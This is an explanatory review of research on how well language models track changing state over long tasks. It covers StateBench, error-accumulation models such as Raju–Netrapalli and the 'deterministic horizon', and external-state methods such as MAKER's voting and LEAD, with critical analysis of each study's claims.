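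In principle, a transformer can solve every set-once problem at any length, even with limited numerical precision, because it only has to find one mention of the variable. These transformers still failed on long set-once lists. They had learned a method that worked for the lengths they had seen, so the failure came from training, not from a limit on what the architecture can express.

The Gated DeltaNets stayed perfect on the first three levels up to 64,000 updates. On swaps, they were perfect up to 256 updates. Beyond that, only the full version held up, while the restricted version, whose updates can't flip a memory, got worse immediately. The hybrids did about as well as the recurrent layers inside them.

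The designs differed most on swaps, as the theory suggests, but none tracked swaps reliably at every length. The full Gated DeltaNet could in theory track them indefinitely, but the solution it learned from short lists broke down after a few thousand updates.

### Models trained on ordinary text

The second experiment used models trained on general text and code but not on StateBench. The two largest, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, have 7 billion parameters each and come from the research institute Ai2. Olmo 3 is a transformer, while Olmo Hybrid, described in *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), also has recurrent layers.

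The models chose among five possible final states, so guessing would score 20%. Nearly all did well on variables set once. On overwritten variables, the 7-billion-parameter models got only about 90% right. Their accuracy slipped even on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of their training, and fell noticeably on longer ones. On swaps, every model did no better than guessing at every length.

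Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers can flip a stored value, and a hybrid of the same type with 275 million parameters learned to track swaps when trained on them. Yet Olmo Hybrid, with 25 times as many parameters, did no better than the transformer. These layers make tracking possible, but models apparently don't learn to use them that way from ordinary text.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points to a likely reason. The study turned permutations into records of Python sessions in which the code shuffles variables, then trained models to predict the text token by token. Transformers learned the task only when the records printed the variables' values often. Among the designs compared, only DeltaNet with an update that can flip its memory learned to track reliably. In one trained network, a single attention-like unit in layer 12 did the tracking, and it was the only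 one that consistently set its update factor to 2, which produces a full reflection. Ordinary code rarely prints every variable after every line, so a model trained on it sees many updates and few of their results.

### The same problem in different words

Each StateBench problem comes in six wordings. One is plain code with whole numbers. Four others describe copying the contents of spreadsheet cells, painting cubes, moving people between rooms and changing the colours of status lights. In the rooms version, a copy is written as "Taylor moves to Bob's current location", with Taylor as the spare variable. The sixth imitates RULER, a widely used test of long inputs, by hiding sentences about "special magic numbers" for words such as "hollow" and "golden" in an essay.

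The wording strongly affected the models trained on ordinary text. Small models scored almost perfectly on set-once problems in the RULER style but close to chance on the same problems about spreadsheet cells. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer lists in the RULER style. Models did better on the RULER version even though it surrounds the updates with irrelevant prose. They may have seen similar tests in training, or they may find distinctive words easier to look up than cell names such as A1 and B1. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

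For each model, the team reported the highest score from any of the six wordings. The 90% on overwritten variables is therefore a best case, and someone who tested the same models only with spreadsheets would have concluded that they could hardly track anything. The chance-level scores on swaps are more convincing because none of the six wordings produced a better score.

### Four commercial models

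The third experiment tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. These models had to write out the final values instead of choosing among five answers, which brings chance accuracy close to zero.

All four models did well on variables that were set once and on variables that were overwritten. On additions and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance as inputs grew from 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Judging by the length of StateBench's median and longest problems, one update takes roughly 15 to 25 tokens, so the collapse came somewhere between 400 and 4,000 updates, or about 130 to 1,400 swaps.

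The failure on additions is the more surprising of the two, because the theoretical case against transformers rests on swaps of five or more objects. A transformer can in principle handle StateBench's third level in one pass, so something else must explain the collapse there. The models may have lacked practice, as the small transformers did on long lists, or they may have made occasional mistakes in written arithmetic and carried them forward.

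Which explanation is more likely depends on how much the models could write before answering, which StateBench doesn't report. Its appendices describe the problems, proofs and wordings in detail, but they give no reasoning setting or token limit for the four commercial models and don't mention whether the models could run code.

The companies' documentation gives some indication of whether the models reasoned before answering. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't turn that model's reasoning off, and it runs at medium effort by default. Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists low, medium and high reasoning levels, and its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives medium as the default. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also accept a setting of "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Claude and Gemini could almost certainly write out some reasoning, while the two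 OpenAI models may have answered without any.

The output limit probably doesn't explain Gemini's collapse. The model can write up to 65,536 tokens, and noting the new value after each update takes perhaps five, so even 4,000 updates would need only about 20,000. But a model on a medium setting may stop reasoning long before it reaches its limit, and nobody has published what these models wrote.

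It is easier to guess that the models had no tools. A few lines of code can apply any of these lists without error, so a model that could run code would probably not have scored near zero at 10,000 tokens. It would still have had to retype the list into its program, which becomes a burden on longer inputs.

None of the four is its maker's most capable model. OpenAI ranks GPT-6 Astra above Sol and Luna, and describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest in the family. Anthropic places its Fable and Mythos models above Opus. The scores show that capable models of late 2026 still fail at this task under unspecified settings, but they don't establish the best that any current model can do.

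### What written reasoning adds, and where it runs out

Other studies suggest that the missing settings matter. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, as agents that had to track where four files were and which were locked. It measured how well the files' state could be read from the models' activations. When Qwen3-8B first wrote its own reasoning about the history it had seen, the readout improved for every file, and for Qwen3.5-9B it improved for three of the four. When the models were given reasoning written for a different history, the readout got worse for every file. So the benefit came from working through the actual events, not just from having more text to process.

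That reasoning takes many tokens. The researchers allowed 3,000 per attempt, and 106 of Qwen3-8B's 400 attempts used them all. In some of these the model had got stuck repeating itself, but in more than half it had not, and the limit may have cut it off before it finished.

A code world model is a language model trained to predict what each line of a program does to its variables. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested such models, which write out the state at every step, on Python programs that rearrange five variables over 8 to 128 steps. On long programs, the models failed mostly by writing down the wrong next command rather than by applying a command incorrectly. A model that keeps its state in text can therefore lose its place in the program while still making every update correctly.

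*LEAPS*, by Yen and colleagues, is the closest independent check on StateBench, and it does report its settings. Commercial models ran at medium effort, and open reasoning models got 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning. One task asks how many coins are in certain piles after a long series of changes. In the standard version, 10% of the changes swap two piles and the rest add or remove one coin. Raising the share of swaps to 90% cut four models' scores by as much as half on shorter inputs. At 128,000 tokens, scores on both versions were about 60%, lower than a reader would get by repeating the starting numbers.

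Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which gives credit for near misses. A model is off by one if it overlooks an added coin, but can be off by dozens if it overlooks a swap. The comparison fits StateBench's ranking of additions below swaps, but it can't show how much more often models lose track of a swap.

In the same tests, Yen and colleagues gave models a list of orders in a simulated stock market, then gave them the same list in reverse. Apart from one model on short inputs, the scores mostly differed by less than three points. A person who keeps a running record would find the reversed list much harder, so the models probably weren't processing the orders one after another.

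In the cups and balls task, many reasoning models went through the operations one by one and failed to get the answer as a result. The task has 100 tables with five cups each. Every swap happens at a random table and the question concerns only one table, so about 99 of every 100 swaps are irrelevant. One Qwen 3.5 model listed them anyway and ran out of tokens partway through swap 817, without giving an answer. Across the *LEAPS* tasks, raising the reasoning budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes improved scores, but raising it to 32,000 helped little more.

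## Why does accuracy fall so sharply as the task gets longer?

The commercial models in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* fell to chance on long lists of swaps, and the reasoning models of 2025 solved five-disk Hanoi towers but failed almost all eight-disk ones. Even a very small error rate at each step would produce a steep fall, because one wrong step usually spoils the answer, so the fall does not necessarily mean that an ability runs out at a certain size.

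### Small errors multiply

If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors can go ten times as far. Sinha and colleagues put this into a formula. The longest task that a model finishes with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, which for a 50% success rate means 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The three models would look almost the same on a test with a single step, so the team argues that short tests hide progress. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in 2023 for a gloomier argument, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive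 model writes one token at a time and builds on what it has already written.)

Sinha and colleagues then looked for the longest list of words whose values a model could look up and add in a single answer, with at least 80% of the answers right. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step were equally reliable, GPT-5 would get 99.99% of its steps right and Gemini 99.8%. That difference of less than 0.2 percentage points lets GPT-5 handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini's. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which had to answer without written reasoning, failed beyond six words. All of these tasks are sums, and the models would probably manage fewer steps with swaps.

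If a model made errors at a constant rate per move, its accuracy would fall more gradually than Apple's researchers measured on the Tower of Hanoi. The task would have to become 22 times as long for accuracy to fall from 90% to 10%. An eight-disk tower takes 255 moves, about eight times as many as a five-disk tower. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 95% of the five-disk towers, a constant error rate would have left it solving 66% of the eight-disk ones, but it solved almost none. Either its errors became more frequent as the task grew, or something else lowered its accuracy, such as the tendency to cut long reasoning short.

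Sinha and colleagues found that errors do become more frequent, at least in models that answer without reasoning first. They gave Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, one word per message to add to a running sum. All but the two smallest got the first sum right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by the fifteenth message in more than half of its attempts.

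Researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation and checked the models' accuracy at message 100. When every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When some earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, and larger models held up no better than small ones. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

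On tests that demand a perfect answer, an attempt fails at the first mistake, so the influence of earlier mistakes on later ones can't explain a collapse. Only the error rate after a flawless start matters. Longer texts raised that rate in the small models but hardly at all in the large ones.

### Attention errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, trace the mistakes to attention, the part of a transformer that gives each earlier token a weight when the network computes the next one. To add two long numbers, a model needs only two digits and a carry at each step, so the rest of the text should get no weight. In practice, they argue, it gets a little. Each irrelevant token shifts the internal result slightly, and the shifts add up as the text grows. Once the total passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. Smaller totals do no harm because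 the model must choose one token from a fixed set, which rounds them away.

Their formula for the share of perfect answers is:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task. γ(s, x) is the area under the curve t^(s−1)e^(−t) between 0 and x, and Γ(s) is the whole area under it, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. The two numbers to fit to the data are q, the number of directions in which the internal result can drift toward a wrong token, and r, the amount of drift each unit of length adds, relative to the threshold. Raju and Netrapalli fix α, which describes how the drift grows with length, at 1.

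With q = 2 and α = 1, the formula reduces to accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). This is the chance that a dart aimed at the centre of a round board hits the board, if its sideways and vertical misses are random and their typical size grows in proportion to c. The next table uses r = 0.0001. Its last column is for a constant error rate, chosen to give the same accuracy at a length of 100.

| Length | Raju–Netrapalli formula | Constant error rate |
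|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

The formula's predicted accuracy stays near 100% for longer than under a constant error rate and then drops faster, which looks more like a collapse. Under this version of the formula, a model that solves 95% of 31-move towers would solve about 4% of 255-move towers, much closer to Apple's result than the 66% from a constant error rate. On very long tasks, however, the formula predicts more successes than a constant error rate does.

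For very long tasks, the formula has accuracy falling as c^(−αq). The paper's appendix gives this exponent, but its main text mistakenly gives −2αq. When x is small, γ(q/2, x) is proportional to x^(q/2), and x is proportional to c^(−2α), so the exponents multiply to −αq. This matches the table, where doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts accuracy to a quarter, as c⁻² predicts. The main text's exponent would cut it to a sixteenth. The error does not affect the fitted curves, which use the full formula.

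The choice of α matters more. If the shifts pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the total would grow with the square root of the length (α = ½). They add up fully (α = 1) only if they point the same way. Raju and Netrapalli think they do because their tasks use few different tokens, so a model repeats the same small error many times. But α = ½ and α = 1 fit their results equally well on average, and the best-fitting value was 0.74. They prefer 1 because it gives small values of q, which they can interpret as the number of plausible wrong tokens.

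Preliminary tests by Sinha and colleagues suggest that errors may not be simply random. Taking the most common of several answers barely lengthened the lists of numbers that models could add. If each attempt went wrong at its own random step, the wrong answers would mostly differ from one another and the right one would usually be the most common.

### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with written reasoning. They usually gave each model 200 prompts at each length. The eight tasks were:

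- reversing a list
- choosing the numbers with the largest sum from a list, with no two of them next to each other
- a chain of multiplications and additions
- the Tower of Hanoi
- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed procedure
- addition of binary numbers
- multiplication of a long number by 7,869

In the chain, a model repeatedly multiplies a running value by one number and adds another, and the order of the steps matters. Starting from 3, "times 1, plus 3" followed by "times 2, plus 4" gives 16, and reversing the steps gives 13.

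For the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to write the first c moves for ten disks, and the prompt supplied the rule. To find which disk to move, you write the move's number in binary and count the zeros at the end. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, which ends in two zeros, so the third-smallest disk moves. The prompt also gave the direction in which each disk cycles around the pegs. The researchers labelled the disks randomly so that a model could not recite a memorised solution.

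The models only had to track where each disk was, yet their accuracy still fell with length along the predicted curve. In the fitted curves, accuracy drops to 50% at roughly 37 moves for R1, 70 for Flash and 130 for Pro. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulating errors explain Apple's Hanoi result better than a failure of reasoning. Their conclusion is more convincing because the models were given the rule, but the number of moves can't be the only factor. R1 solved 18% of Apple's eight-disk towers, which take 255 moves, while its curve for relabelled disks would give well under 1% at that length. The familiar version of the puzzle is probably easier to carry out than one with scrambled labels and a rule in binary.

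The formula failed on ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods at different lengths. They wrote a new prompt that never mentioned addition and told the model to split the numbers into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair and carry. Pro's results then followed the formula's curve. This supports their guess, but the formula doesn't account for a model's choice of method, and in ordinary use nobody tells the model which one to use.

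If stray attention causes the errors, labels that make the right tokens easier to find should help. In a multiplication test, Flash was prompted to turn both numbers into polynomials, so that 34 became 4 + 3x and every digit had a label for its place. Based on the fitted values, Flash's accuracy fell to 50% at about 17 digits with this prompt, compared with about 8 for Flash and 12 for Pro with the plain prompt. But the new prompt also changed the procedure, required every coefficient on its own line and included an instruction to check the conversions. Any of these changes could have helped without the labels.

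The experiments support the shape of the curve more strongly than the explanation behind it. Nobody measured the drift inside these models, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth declines. The fitted values of q are also hard to interpret. In the chain of multiplications and additions, every running value lies between −9 and 9, so there are 19 possible answers for all three models. Yet q was 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for R1 and 1.0 for Pro. For Pro's addition by the prescribed procedure, q was 0.56, which can't be a number of wrong tokens.

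### An error rate that grows with every step

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, also attribute the fall in accuracy to attention, but they describe the chance of error as rising with each step of the reasoning. On step d it is ε₀ + γd/L, where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ sets how fast it grows, and L is the number of steps over which a model can still make good use of its earlier text. For GPT-4o they use ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and L = 150, so the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, reaching 3% on step 10 and 5% on step 30.

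The chance of completing m steps without an error is at most exp(−S), where S is the sum of the error rates. Here S is about 0.02m + 0.0005m². Setting exp(−S) to one half gives:

0.0005m² + 0.02m = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

Multiplying by 2,000 gives m² + 40m = 1,386, whose positive solution is m = −20 + √1,786 ≈ 22.3. Guo and colleagues call this length, where accuracy falls to 50%, the deterministic horizon. If the error rate stayed constant at 2%, the horizon would be about 35 steps. The formula gives an accuracy of 78% at 10 steps and 35% at 30, and GPT-4o scored 78% and 34%.

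Those numbers come from a puzzle called PermutationProbe, with depths of up to 60. The model gets a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and must turn it into a target row by swapping neighbours, writing down the new row after each swap. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target always brings the row one move closer, so a model that knows this rule can apply it without searching. This makes the puzzle more like the Tower of Hanoi than a Rubik's cube.

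Both formulas are based on errors in attention, but their predictions differ for long tasks. If GPT-4o's error rate keeps rising as Guo and colleagues assume, the model would almost never complete 200 swaps correctly. Raju and Netrapalli's formula, with q = 2 and the same 50% point, predicts about nine successes in 1,000 attempts. The puzzles stop at 60 moves, where the two predictions differ by only a few percentage points.

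### Solvers, prompts and extra training

Guo and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, which dates from November 2025. The models solved the puzzles by written reasoning alone, with the exact length of the shortest solution in the prompt, with encouragement to reason for longer, or with a solver that returned the moves. These are the percentages for six of the models on puzzles deeper than 20 moves, along with each model's 50% point:

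| Model | Reasoning alone | Told the length | Urged to reason longer | With solver | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.2 | 20.8 | 17.8 | 76.1 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 22.1 | 19.0 | 78.3 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6 | 29.8 | 25.3 | 85.2 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 34.2 | 29.1 | 89.7 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 93.6 | 27 |
| o3-mini | 42.1 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 94.2 | 31 |

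The 12 models solved 17 to 42% of these puzzles by reasoning alone and 76 to 94% with a solver. The solver both chose the moves and tracked the row, so the gap reflects the benefit of a perfect tool and not just the effect of state tracking. Guo and colleagues describe it as an upper limit on the benefit of tools. Even with the solver, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% on the shallowest puzzles to 82% on those deeper than 50 moves, presumably because it still had to write out the solver's moves.

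The team found the same pattern on seven other kinds of task, including tracing program variables, navigating websites and writing database queries. GPT-4o's 50% point stayed between 19 and 24 steps on every task where they report one.

Guo and colleagues want to rule out the possibility that models can track the state but prefer short answers. Encouraging GPT-4o to reason longer raised its score by only 0.8 points, which counts against this explanation. Telling models the length of the solution helped more, by 4 to 7 points, so they did lose some puzzles by stopping at the wrong place. In a sample of 2,847 failed attempts, 35% involved items in the wrong position, 27% a wrongly applied move, 21% stopping too early and 11% going in circles. In one example, a model had to swap the second and third items of 1 3 4 2 5 and wrote 1 4 2 3 5 instead of 1 4 3 2 5.

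In the main training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions, each with every intermediate row written out. Its score on puzzles deeper than 20 moves rose from 18.4% to 19.3%. This 0.9-point gain is smaller than the usual difference between two runs of the same test, about 1.5 points.

Training raised accuracy on easy puzzles (depths up to 10) from 86.5% to 92.7%, which nearly halved the failures. The gain shrank to 3.7 points at depths 11 to 20, 1.6 at 21 to 30, and 0.2 beyond 40. If training had made the model more reliable at every step, accuracy on deep puzzles should have risen a lot too. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training can lower the starting error rate but not the rate at which errors grow.

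### Is there a ceiling?

In their slides for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Guo and colleagues argue for "a hard architectural ceiling" on what models can track. The plain-language summary of *The Deterministic Horizon* describes a collapse in accuracy past 19 to 31 steps that harder training does not fix. Both claims go well beyond what the experiments support.

GPT-4o's accuracy declines smoothly from 88% at the shallowest depths to 7% at the deepest, so it has to cross 50% somewhere, and nothing breaks down at that point. The "horizon" depends on how much accuracy is required. With the same fitted numbers, it would be 2.4 steps at 95% and about 51 steps at 10%.

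The evidence from training comes from one model with 8 billion parameters and 5,000 examples, which is an acknowledged limitation. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained from scratch to write out every intermediate result went more than four times past the supposed ceiling. Because they were trained only on that task, their success is little evidence about a general-purpose model, but it does show that attention can get past that ceiling.

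Guo and colleagues also give a theorem for the maximum information attention can pass on in one step. With common estimates of GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has not published, the maximum is about 18,400 bits, while the positions of 16 items take 44 bits. They conclude that total capacity is not what limits the models, so the theorem does not explain why errors appear after twenty steps. The 50% point comes from the fitted error rates.

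One proposed explanation for the rising error rate is that attention spreads more thinly over a longer text, an effect measured in open models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the spread averaged 4.21 bits and grew by 0.023 bits per step, or about 0.5% of the average. In the formula fitted to GPT-4o, the error rate starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per step, or 5% of its starting value. If errors rose in proportion to the spread, the spread would account for only about 11% of that growth. Accuracy did fall as the spread rose, with a correlation of −0.74 in the Llama model, but anything that increases steadily during a long answer would correlate with accuracy in this way.

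The growth in the error rate per step is less certain than the formula suggests. The researchers inferred it from how often GPT-4o solved whole puzzles at each depth. Deep puzzles also had longer rows, since eight items never need more than 28 swaps, and a longer row is probably harder to copy correctly. If so, a model with a constant error rate for each row length would seem to make more mistakes per step on deep puzzles. Guo and colleagues point out that tasks with a fixed state size gave similar 50% points. That suggests row length is not the main cause of the failures, but it doesn't show that errors become more frequent with each step. The output limit is a less likely explanation for the failures. It was 8,192 visible tokens, and it or a timeout cut off only 12 of 2,880 sampled failures.

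The link to the architecture rests on four open models. Their 50% points rise from 19 and 20 steps for the two small models to 28 for the two large ones, roughly in line with the square root of the number of attention heads, the units that each compute their own attention weights. But the large models are also bigger in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that a formula based on total size would fit equally well. Another result is hard to reconcile with the idea of a horizon. Llama-3.3-70B has a later 50% point than GPT-4o, 28 steps against 22, yet it solves fewer of the puzzles deeper than 20 moves. For both results to be right, its accuracy would have to drop very steeply just after its 50% point.

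Guo and colleagues have weakened several claims since the first version of their paper. The first abstract described the training result as "confirming an architectural ceiling", and the current wording is softer. They originally presented the limit on training gains as a theorem but call it an empirical finding in the slides. The reported gain from fine-tuning has changed from 3.2% to 0.9 points, and the gain that would support the rival explanation has changed from more than 30% to at least 5 points. They also compare the rows a model's output gives as reached with the rows its moves actually produce. They first used this comparison to decide between the two explanations, but in the slides they treat it as a measure of drift and "not as a test between the accounts".

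Results from other models are also evidence against a fixed limit of 19 to 31 steps. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with 80% accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fitted accuracy on the relabelled Tower of Hanoi falls to 50% at about 130 moves. On StateBench, the commercial models of September 2026 fell to chance only somewhere between about 130 and 1,400 swaps. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, mostly failed after only eight rotations in the test by He and colleagues. The length at which a model fails depends heavily on the model, the task and the wording.

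The slides also list results that would change the authors' minds, including tool-free reasoning that matches the solver's 76 to 94% beyond the horizon. GPT-5 already reaches 80% on sums about seventy times as long as the longest horizon in the paper. Sums are easier than swaps, but Guo and colleagues include chains of additions and multiplications among their tasks and report a horizon of 24 steps for GPT-4o on them. The small networks that wrote out every step meet the slides' condition on a task where order matters. Nobody appears to have published PermutationProbe scores for models released in the second half of 2026.

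## Does it help to keep the state outside the model?

If errors build up as a model's text gets longer, one remedy is to keep the text short. A program can store the current state and make a new call to the model for every move. Each call contains only the rules, the state and a question about the next move. The model therefore doesn't see mistakes in its earlier reasoning, and the thousandth call is no longer than the first. The model still chooses every move, unlike when a solver does the planning.

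With the state stored outside it, a small model completed a million Tower of Hanoi moves without an error. This approach has worked less well on other tasks, either because the model got the same step wrong every time or because the stored state left out something the model needed.

### A million moves, one call at a time

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system that Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used in November 2025 to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. MAKER ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI.

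Each call gave the model the position of every disk, the previous move and the standard rule, which is to alternate between moving the smallest disk and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The previous move is part of the state here because without it the model would have to work out whether to move the smallest disk next.

The model answered with a move and the resulting position, and a program copied that position into the next call. The program stored the state but did not compute it, so any mistake that got through would have carried over into every later call.

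The team tested several models on single moves from puzzles of different sizes, and the error rate per move hardly changed with the number of disks. That fits the design, since each extra disk adds only one number to the prompt. Small models did about as well as more expensive reasoning models, so the team could choose a model by price.

A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong, about the rate GPT-4.1 mini achieved with short answers, has practically no chance of getting a million moves right in a row. MAKER therefore queries the model several times for each move.

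### What voting gains and what it costs

MAKER collects answers to the same question until one is k votes ahead of every other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and every wrong answer is the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. For every series of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, there is a mirror-image series in which the wrong answer wins. The two series differ by k votes, so the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability:

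1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model is right 99% of the time, the odds that a single answer is correct are 99 to 1. A lead of three votes raises them to 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. That still means about one mistake in a million moves, which leaves only a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without one. A lead of four votes raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of finishing without a mistake to 99%.

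Each vote moves the right answer ahead by 2p − 1 votes on average, so a move takes about k/(2p − 1) calls. This table gives the smallest lead that provides at least a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle:

| Errors per call | Lead needed | Chance of finishing | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 4 | 98.9% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 97.6% | 10.0 |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. With a 1% error rate, a 30-disk puzzle of more than a billion moves would need a lead of six votes instead of four.

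Voting becomes expensive when each call covers many moves, because two long answers rarely match exactly. According to Meyerson and colleagues' formula, running a model that makes errors on 1% of moves would cost about twice as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 17,000 times as much with 1,000 moves per call.

In the full run, the team accepted a move once it led by three votes, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct. Most moves needed only the first three votes. This was a single run. Every prompt included the strategy, so the run tested whether the model could carry out a strategy, not whether it could find one.

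In a preliminary experiment, the team also had the model split up a task by itself. They used some calls to GPT-4.1 mini to propose ways to divide a long multiplication into two simpler problems, and other calls to vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and got 95% of six-digit pairs right.

### When the votes agree on a mistake

The voting formula assumes that mistakes are independent. If something about a particular position misleads the model, extra votes may only repeat the mistake.

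MAKER reduces this risk by rejecting any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including a position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong. In one long answer, the model incorrectly treated disk 2 as movable while disk 1 was on top of it. This gave it three legal moves when the rule should have left only one, and it kept reconsidering until it reached that call's 2,048-token limit.

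Discarding long or badly formatted answers made it less likely that several votes would be wrong on the same move, though long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. If mistakes were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. The team found many more such moves when it accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

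The hardest move took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and two kinds of wrong answer came from reading one peg in the wrong direction. In both, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto it. One kind put 13 at the start of the peg's list and the other put it at the end, so MAKER counted them as different answers and split the wrong votes. If MAKER had compared only the moves, those votes would have counted together against the right answer.

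### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

In March 2026, Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé showed in *LEAD* that one call per move can fail on a puzzle that looks easier. They compared three ways of running a model that already has the optimal strategy: writing the whole solution in one answer, writing any number of moves before a new call continues from the position reached, and making one move per call.

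Asking for one move per call generally worked best on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The exception was GPT-5.2, which did better on the larger Checker Jumping boards when it could write several moves before restarting. Both tests used models from before the second half of 2026, and ran GPT-5.2 and o4-mini at low reasoning effort.

On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any single move, low enough for voting to correct. On Checker Jumping, the models got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time, starting at 12 checkers of each colour for o4-mini and 15 for GPT-5.2. Voting lowers accuracy on such moves. If 40% of the answers are right and the other 60% all contain the same mistake, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes only 23% of the time.

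The models usually chose the right move on these boards but wrote down the new position incorrectly. They had to write the board as a row of letters, with R for red and B for blue. On its hardest moves, o4-mini tended to leave an R out of a long run of Rs when another R joined it, while GPT-5.2 added an extra B. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols. Hanoi disks avoid the problem because each has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

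Another remedy would be to count the letters. A board with 13 checkers of each colour can't have 12 Rs, so a simple program could reject the row and ask the model again. MAKER made a similar check on its disks, but the voting system that Pushkin and Abbé used for comparison did not. They doubt that discarding suspicious answers would catch mistakes a model makes consistently, but counting letters would catch the main mistakes they report on the hardest moves. Their experiment therefore probably exaggerates how badly using one call per move has to fail on this puzzle.

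The paper's own method, also called LEAD, gives the model a little more context. It first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if they all match. If they don't, it prompts the model to write the next eight moves from the current position, and again from the position before it. It discards any series that contradicts moves already made and counts the disputed move in each remaining series as a vote. It repeats this until one answer leads by three votes.

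In one case, GPT-5.2 did worse when it was given only the current position than when it had just written out the moves leading up to it. With 15 checkers of each colour, the model got a particular move right 50% of the time when asked for it directly, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier and wrote both moves, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

The puzzle with 11 checkers of each colour takes 143 moves, and o4-mini solved it 14% of the time with single calls, 76% with voting and 100% with LEAD. With 12 checkers, it succeeded 0%, 16% and 56% of the time. With 13, LEAD succeeded 76% of the time, but it solved none of the 13-checker puzzles when Pushkin and Abbé stopped combining answers from different starting positions.

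The extra context greatly increases token use. At 12 checkers, o4-mini used about 380,000 tokens per attempt with single calls, 1.3 million with voting and 5.6 million with LEAD. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers, but each attempt took about 43.5 million tokens for 323 moves, or roughly 135,000 tokens per move.

### Showing the model the board after every move

MAKER and LEAD both rely on the model to write the next position correctly. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had a simulator track the position instead. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moves one disk in a simulated Tower of Hanoi. The simulator blocked illegal moves and showed the model the new position after each move.

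Keeping the state outside the model did not prevent the collapse, which came at fewer disks than when the same models wrote the whole solution in one answer. The models could not make illegal moves or lose track of the disks, but they kept returning to earlier positions. At eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated what it had done there about 40% of the time, even though the prompt contained a full list of its moves.

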